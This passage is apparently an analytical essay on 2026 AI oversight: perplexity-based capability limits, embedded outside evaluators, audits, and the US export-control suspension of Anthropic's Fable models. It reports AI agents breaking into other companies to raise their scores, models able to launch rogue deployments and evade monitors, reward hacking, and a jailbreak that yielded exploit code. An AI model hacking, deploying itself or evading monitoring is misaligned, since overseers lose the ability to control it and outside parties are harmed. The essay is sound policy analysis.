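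The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI has automated that step for internet access. Its monitoring stops the job if it detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model that was quietly doing its safety research badly would be much harder to catch. Control Room could still make an outside order to halt easier to carry out, but OpenAI's staff would operate it.

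### A limit on prediction

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a number that all developers could use to measure their progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what AI can do comes from training a model to predict text, so how well a model predicts text is a good guide to how capable it is.

The usual measure of this is perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To test the model, a developer takes text it has not trained on and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N, then

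loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 50, 25, 80 and 10 percent. Their product is 0.01, so the loss is −ln(0.01)/4, or about 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. This means the model's average uncertainty was roughly that of a choice among three equally likely tokens. A better model might give 50, 50, 80 and 20 percent, for a loss of 0.80 and a perplexity of 2.2. Lower numbers mean better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a loss that no model may go below.

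OpenAI measures loss on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports the company's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the mathematics model, and would reach about 50 percent at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The dispute over where to set a limit might therefore be about differences in loss of a few hundredths.

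On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a proposal for the industry. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The two write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

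The measure does not fully fit this aim, because perplexity compares models with each other and no obvious value marks the point where a model is twice as capable as a person. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, pointing out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer could know that its next model would reach 0.70 without knowing what the model could do.

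### What perplexity misses

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

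First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterward, during reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists some models that show how much this matters. The last column is a general capability index, where higher is better.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
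| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed that no model could have a loss below 0.90, the agreement would have allowed o3 but forbidden GPT-4.5, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about OpenAI's curve, which shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress made in those years.

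To estimate how much a limit would slow progress, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models' scores (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, freezing perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, because companies under a limit would move money and researchers into reinforcement learning. That could speed up progress there, or the companies might use up the easy gains and slow down.

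Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This drawback should worry overseers most. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever raises its score, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into other companies while trying to raise theirs. A badly chosen limit could therefore slow AI development and also make AI less safe.

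Companies could still manipulate the number by changing the training or the format of the test, since a limit would give them a reason to make their models look weaker than they are. The simplest way might be to change the tokens. If a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a text of 1,000 characters cut into 250 tokens, its total loss is 225. Another model could predict the same text equally well but cut it into 200 longer tokens, which would raise its loss per token to about 1.13. Because a higher loss suggests a weaker model, the second model would seem to be well within the limit. Testers could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which gives 0.225 for both models. It would be harder to deal with a company that left certain material out of pretraining and taught it to the model later.

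Even so, a limit on loss has an advantage over the MIRI treaty's limits on computing, because it would account for gains from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on operations would miss. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from those gains.

Anthropic would rather combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. A combination would be harder to game than perplexity alone. But someone would have to decide what happens when the measures conflict, as they would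 if a company's models were improving slowly overall but getting much better at evading monitoring.

### Who would set, measure and enforce a limit

Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. As Constantin points out, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

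In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits and promise not to cross one until it understood and could monitor its models well enough. Like OpenAI in September, each company would measure its own progress, judge its own monitoring, and announce that it was ready to continue.

According to oaoage, each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can't yet compare the losses, only how fast the curves fall. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test data is limited. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but agrees that it's possible.

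An independent tester could solve much of this by keeping a secret collection of text and testing every company's models on it. The tester would need access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning, and would need to know about models the company never planned to release. Ideally, the tester would also test models during training, because a company can watch the loss fall and stop a run before it crosses the limit. All this requires someone inside the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic had only just begun to let outside evaluators in when the proposal appeared.

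OpenAI agrees in principle that companies shouldn't be left to police themselves. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes that frontier companies "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress for mandatory requirements and independent assessment. Lehane also wants developers to start building voluntary standards immediately, "with or without government support". Altman has linked the perplexity proposal to a White House accord in which companies agreed to establish safety standards.

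In September, however, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". For now, bad publicity would be a greater risk than regulatory action for a company that broke a shared limit.

### Keeping a promise while rivals catch up

Altman and Brockman say the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. OpenAI's own pauses suggest that a company can be somewhat cautious on its own and still compete. But the two pauses together lasted about 25 days, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training, so a limit that held a company back for a year would be a much harder test.

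In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, according to Axios. Its reasons included what would happen if one developer paused and the others didn't. A company that writes its own safety policy can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. OpenAI was also revising its own rules in August.

A pause could be very costly. Axios reported in the summer that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Investors who had paid for rapid progress would pressure any chief executive who gave it up.

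A shared limit holds only if every company keeps to it. If five companies each had a 90 percent chance of doing so for a year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would comply is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. In practice, the decisions would affect one another, because a company that suspected a rival of cheating would have a reason to cheat too. Each company would be measuring itself on its own code, so its rivals could easily become suspicious.

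### What competition law may say

Rivals that agree to hold back their products may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn certain agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A limit on AI capability resembles a limit on output in some ways and a safety standard in others, so it is hard to predict how a court would treat it.

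Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agree on a shared limit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and an industry can't defend a restraint by arguing otherwise. AI companies that justified a limit by saying that the race itself was dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a better chance if they defended the limit as a narrow technical standard, open to newcomers and based on evidence about particular risks.

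Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition by limiting "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An agreement to slow AI would differ in that the companies would be holding back a technology they considered dangerous rather than a cleaner one. But the treaty's exemption is for agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, a test that a slowdown could have difficulty meeting.

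A company that sets its own limit and keeps to it whatever its rivals do has probably not made an agreement. Publishing loss figures is also safer than exchanging them privately. However, Altman has said he hopes companies can "agree" to common limits, and anyone suing the companies would quote that.

The accord with the White House might not protect them either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of a scheme to raise prices did not give the oil companies behind it immunity. Congress could pass the kind of exemption Hammond suggests for an industry consortium. The Defense Production Act already offers a narrower one for voluntary agreements that serve national defense. To use it, the companies would have to make their plans under government supervision, and the Attorney General would have to find that no agreement less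 harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose.

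## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

A shared limit on capability would need somebody inside each company to check the measurements. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily began letting outside evaluators work in their offices and see models and records that the public can't.

Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems like the July breach of Hugging Face. It also points out that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model, and that testing the model alone can't reveal these. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo, which studies whether AIs scheme against their developers, would get some of the work it recommends, but the argument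 applies to any evaluator.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried an intermediate approach in early 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how employees used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which confidential facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The public report assesses companies rather than particular models, and METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for new model releases.

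According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the main conclusion is that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". In a rogue deployment, AIs run without permission in pursuit of their own goals, such as getting more compute. "Minimal" matters because starting a rogue deployment is much easier than keeping it hidden while it grows. In October, METR also reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

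All this still depended on what the companies chose to tell METR. Evaluators who work inside a company can look things up for themselves and ask an engineer about anything odd. They don't have to justify each question in advance, a requirement that the METR researcher writing in Planned Obsolescence had found so limiting.

### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to get "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR; Apollo; Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how AI models behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies their internal workings.

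Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in detail. The most complete account of Anthropic's terms from outside the company is a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
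| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team has, with a few exclusions | A handful of models, selected safety tests, records of past runs, and safety case documents |
| More access on request | Anthropic can approve sharing excluded details of a model's design | OpenAI decides |
| Payment | The two are discussing a trial that METR would fund itself | No fee; OpenAI covers compute, equipment and workspace |
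| Redactions | Categories fixed in advance; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Power to stop the company's work | None | None |

METR has six people at Anthropic, with company hardware and desks. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. The six don't get customer data, legally privileged information, or details of model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and could leak it by accident, and because it seldom matters for assessing risk. The second point is probably true of most designs. But if Anthropic adopted a design that let its models reason in a form humans couldn't read, METR would badly need to know, and Anthropic would decide whether to tell it.

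OpenAI gives each assessor access for a specific job. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months there, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitoring missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to teach.

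Goodfire, by contrast, will look inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes this role as much like contract work.

In September, Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily and with credible partners, but doesn't think it keeps Altman's promise. Four narrow studies could well answer their own questions better than six people with free access to the company would, but they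 are less likely to discover a problem that nobody at OpenAI thought to ask about.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic wants them to have expertise, independence, enough access to assess the risks, and freedom to publish. It defines independence as holding no shares in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally.

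The nonprofits come close to this. Transluce takes no fee. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to refuse Anthropic's money. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said the company offered to pay all its outside assessors and that some declined payment on principle.

The consulting firm Accenture is a harder case. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture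 is big enough to survive without the evaluation fee, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt that work too.

Anthropic says that a pooled fund or the government should pay evaluators, and that neither source of money exists yet. Even if companies supplied all the money, a pooled fund would prevent a company from punishing a harsh evaluator by ending its contract, though the company could still refuse to let the evaluator in.

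Evaluators can also have financial ties that don't involve fees. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in favor of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that might later sell to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI's arrangements include conflict-of-interest disclosure rules and cooling-off periods, which limit how soon people can move between OpenAI and its evaluators.

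### What the companies can keep out of the reports

OpenAI used to have more control over what its assessors published. Under the contract terms it released in November 2025, assessors had to submit publications for written approval, and anything they learned from an unreleased model was confidential. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can have parts redacted. OpenAI's terms also let it ask assessors to delay publication.

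Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's employees can use, but one of the old restrictions still bars it from publishing any results about internal-only models. Embedded evaluators are most needed for these models because outsiders can already test the released ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. Review therefore extends beyond the executives who run the company but stays within OpenAI.

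Apollo has a different restriction. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find evidence of this in the logs or ask OpenAI to formally confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it weakened the conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unflattering.

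Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level get only the information they need for a narrow study, and Anthropic has to approve what they publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove material in the agreed categories. METR's six evaluators are at the highest level, with the same publishing rights as the middle level and much more access. They can say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified, as long as they don't reveal what it covers.

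METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the fixed categories in its October announcement. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. It found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration.

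Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

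Anthropic's reason is serious, particularly for anyone who wants AI to go slower, because a detailed explanation of how a company doubled its speed could help its competitors do the same. But Parliament then has to take METR's word for one of the most important facts about AI development, and METR isn't allowed to tell it why. A confidential briefing for the committee would be an obvious compromise, though Anthropic would have to trust the members and their staff to keep its secrets.

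### Evaluators cannot order a halt

Evaluators who find something alarming can tell the company's staff, take it to senior management, and eventually publish, but none of the arrangements lets them stop a training run. Publication could also come too late. Transluce will work for six weeks before OpenAI starts reviewing the report, whereas OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but those examiners report to an agency that can give orders to the bank. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

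Access without a veto is still useful, because a company that ignores a published warning has to explain itself to its employees, its customers and the government. One argument against giving evaluators a veto is that nobody elected METR, and a private group that could shut down frontier research would itself need oversight. An evaluator could instead have the right to take urgent findings straight to a public official who could order a temporary stop, but the voluntary arrangements don't create such an official.

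### Audits required by law

A law could keep companies from withdrawing access. Illinois's SB 315 has a rule on audits. The GAAIA, a federal bill, would use licensed "independent verification organizations", which would also judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate.

Checking whether a company follows its own policy is very different from judging whether the policy is adequate. Suppose a policy requires two employees to approve an AI agent's access to the internet. An auditor could check compliance by looking at the approval records, but to judge adequacy, the auditor would have to decide whether approval by two employees is enough protection against a model that can hack other companies. A company could pass a compliance-only audit by faithfully following a useless policy, and such audits would reward companies for promising little.

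Judgments of adequacy are more valuable but, like the weighted risk estimates in Lifland and colleagues' proposal, easier to dispute or abuse. Licensing also gives officials power over verifiers. An official who wanted to help a favored company could license lenient verifiers or threaten a strict one's license. If companies could choose among licensed verifiers, they would tend to pick the most lenient, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient.

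Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against this. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could revoke accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. A politician who wanted a particular verdict on a company would then have to work through at least two other bodies.

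Without a new statute, governments could also require audits of any AI they buy, with stricter rules for areas such as defense and health. Insurers could demand them too. A company could still refuse an audit, but it would lose customers or pay more for insurance.

### How much an audit can prove

A reader of an audit needs to know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

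At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. The paper describes this level as the highest that auditing had reached in practice by January 2026, and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. AAL-2, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the company as a whole. At AAL-3, auditors would take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither of these two levels was feasible yet.

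METR's position at Anthropic looks like an attempt at AAL-2, since its staff can examine the company's records and practices directly. Transluce's pilot has some of the same features but is too narrow to assess OpenAI as a whole. Neither arrangement would catch a company determined to deceive its evaluators, because they rely on tools that the company's engineers control.

Coverage is another difficulty. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. An evaluator looking for models that work against their developers' intentions could also miss a secret loyalty, because a model that obeys the executive who trained it would be doing what one of its developers intended.

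Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. Each finding should therefore list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that a model is safe to use without internet access would lapse when somebody connected the model to the internet.

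### Vetting the people who look

Anyone who controls permission to test a model can influence the testing without running the tests themselves or changing any results.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable because evaluators see information that criminals and foreign governments would like to steal. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents that METR considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

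The same screening could also remove people whom a company finds inconvenient, as OpenBrain's could in AI 2027. A company could cite "confidentiality" to exclude a researcher who once leaked secrets, but also one who often criticizes it in public. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Evaluators could also publish how many of their proposed staff a company rejected and on what general grounds. A body independent of the company could do the security checks, as governments do for defense contractors, so that the company would have to show a specific conflict of interest before excluding anyone.

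### A small circle of evaluators

Only a few organizations do this work at the frontier, and METR is involved in much of it. It has six people at Anthropic and an agreement to do assessments at OpenAI. During 2026 it tested models from both companies before release, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and wrote the report on four companies. Its president testified to the Senate about the Hugging Face breach. People from METR, Apollo and Transluce also helped write the paper that proposes the assurance levels, though the paper notes that their employers don't necessarily endorse it. So the organizations that companies hire or invite as evaluators are helping to define what a good evaluation is.

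Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Huo (2026) reports wider doubts in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* about the field's independence and whether the science of evaluation is good enough.

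METR's published work is evidence on the other side. On 20 October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of mid-July. METR agreed, but said the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading unpublished examples of worrying behavior, it also judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public version of the company's report suggested. The older terms that applied to this review allowed Anthropic to veto it, but Anthropic didn't remove anything. That is reassuring about both organizations. But METR still accepted the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic's business, so neither has been tested by a finding that would delay a valuable model.

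It would be risky for everyone to rely on METR, even if it were completely honest. A mistake in its methods could affect its work at several companies at once, and redactions make it hard for anyone else to notice. METR also has influence that nobody formally gave it, since a company it refused to vouch for could face trouble with regulators and customers. It has much less power than the Oversight Committee in AI 2027 because it can't give orders, but it still has a lot of influence for one private organization with no public appointment process.

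There are good reasons to keep the group fairly small. Few people understand both how frontier models work and how a test can mislead. The work is also slow. When SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it received 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. An evaluator that works with several companies can notice that one of them is unusually careless. Every additional person could also leak information, which could speed up the development that a slowdown is meant to delay.

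Anthropic tries to limit leaks by separating the six from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets from competitors, but it also keeps METR's other experts from checking the team's reasoning. The earlier report on AI companies improved after more people at METR could discuss the evidence.

A second team of evaluators could be worth the added risk of leaks, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking something important. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 6 percent with six evaluators, 11 percent with twelve, and 45 percent with sixty. Suppose also that one team of six would miss a serious problem 30 percent of the time. If a second team were equally likely to miss it but made its mistakes independently, the chance of both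 missing it would be 9 percent. If both teams had learned the same methods from the same people, that chance could stay close to 30 percent, and the company would have accepted a higher risk of leaks for little benefit.

Anthropic says it eventually wants several teams with METR's level of access, each publishing its own analysis. How much the teams differ matters more than how many there are. They would be a better check if they came from different fields, had different funders, and weren't all chosen by Anthropic.

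## Government orders to suspend or shut down AI systems

Outside evaluators can publish warnings, but only a government can turn a warning into an order. The US government first did this to a frontier model on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By about 10 p.m. that day, Anthropic had switched off both models for all its customers.

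### From a phone call to a shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model. Fable was released to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who use it to find holes in their own software. Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and officials hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

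Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

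The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Digital Today, citing a Politico report, said officials asked the company to take both models down within 24 hours and the company refused. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

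Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. David Sacks said the next day that the reason was Amodei's dismissal of a serious jailbreak and refusal to fix it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency controls even before Fable came out, partly because Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list of Mythos users. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Some observers suspected a grudge because Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply-chain risk".

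The jailbreak looks like weak grounds for the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret. An administration official argued that no other model had reached Mythos' level, which would make any hole in its safeguards more worrying.

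### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

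The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the restriction applied to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States on visas. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting everyone off.

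The legal dispute is mainly about whether using a model through the internet "releases" its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the claim that it does a considerable stretch. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, code or design. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release. The department could argue that a foreign company can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. But people can also reverse-engineer finished software, with difficulty, and the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes it.

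*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the government's framework at least plausible on its face. Export law defines "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. Model weights are the clearest candidate for control, but a rule covering them wouldn't have reached ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests its members doubted existing law went that far.

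The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so it did not have to defend its theory for long.

### How the suspension ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable came back on 1 July.

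By then, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. Some of these promises extended work already under way. Anthropic made the rest while negotiating with a government that could keep the company's best product off the market.

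Members of Congress had trouble finding out what had happened. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask who had evaluated the model, whether other models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process for controls on emerging technology.

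In a letter dated 3 August 2026, U.S. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly accepted that the security concerns might have been real but called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They objected that the department had negotiated out of public view while using a power Congress had delegated to it. They asked how a company could see the evidence, respond to it and appeal, and under what authority officials could informally demand changes to a model by hinting at an export control if the company refused.

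The senators argued that the uncertainty helps China, because customers who can't rely on American models will choose Chinese ones. They wrote that the stock price of one Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the suspension.

Anthropic agrees that governments should have some power to block AI models. Days before the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5, Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against political favoritism. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order lacked the transparent, fair process the company had in mind.

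### Access and development

The June order restricted who could use two finished models. It did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones, and customers kept access to all the company's older models. Nobody has published evidence that the order slowed AI development.

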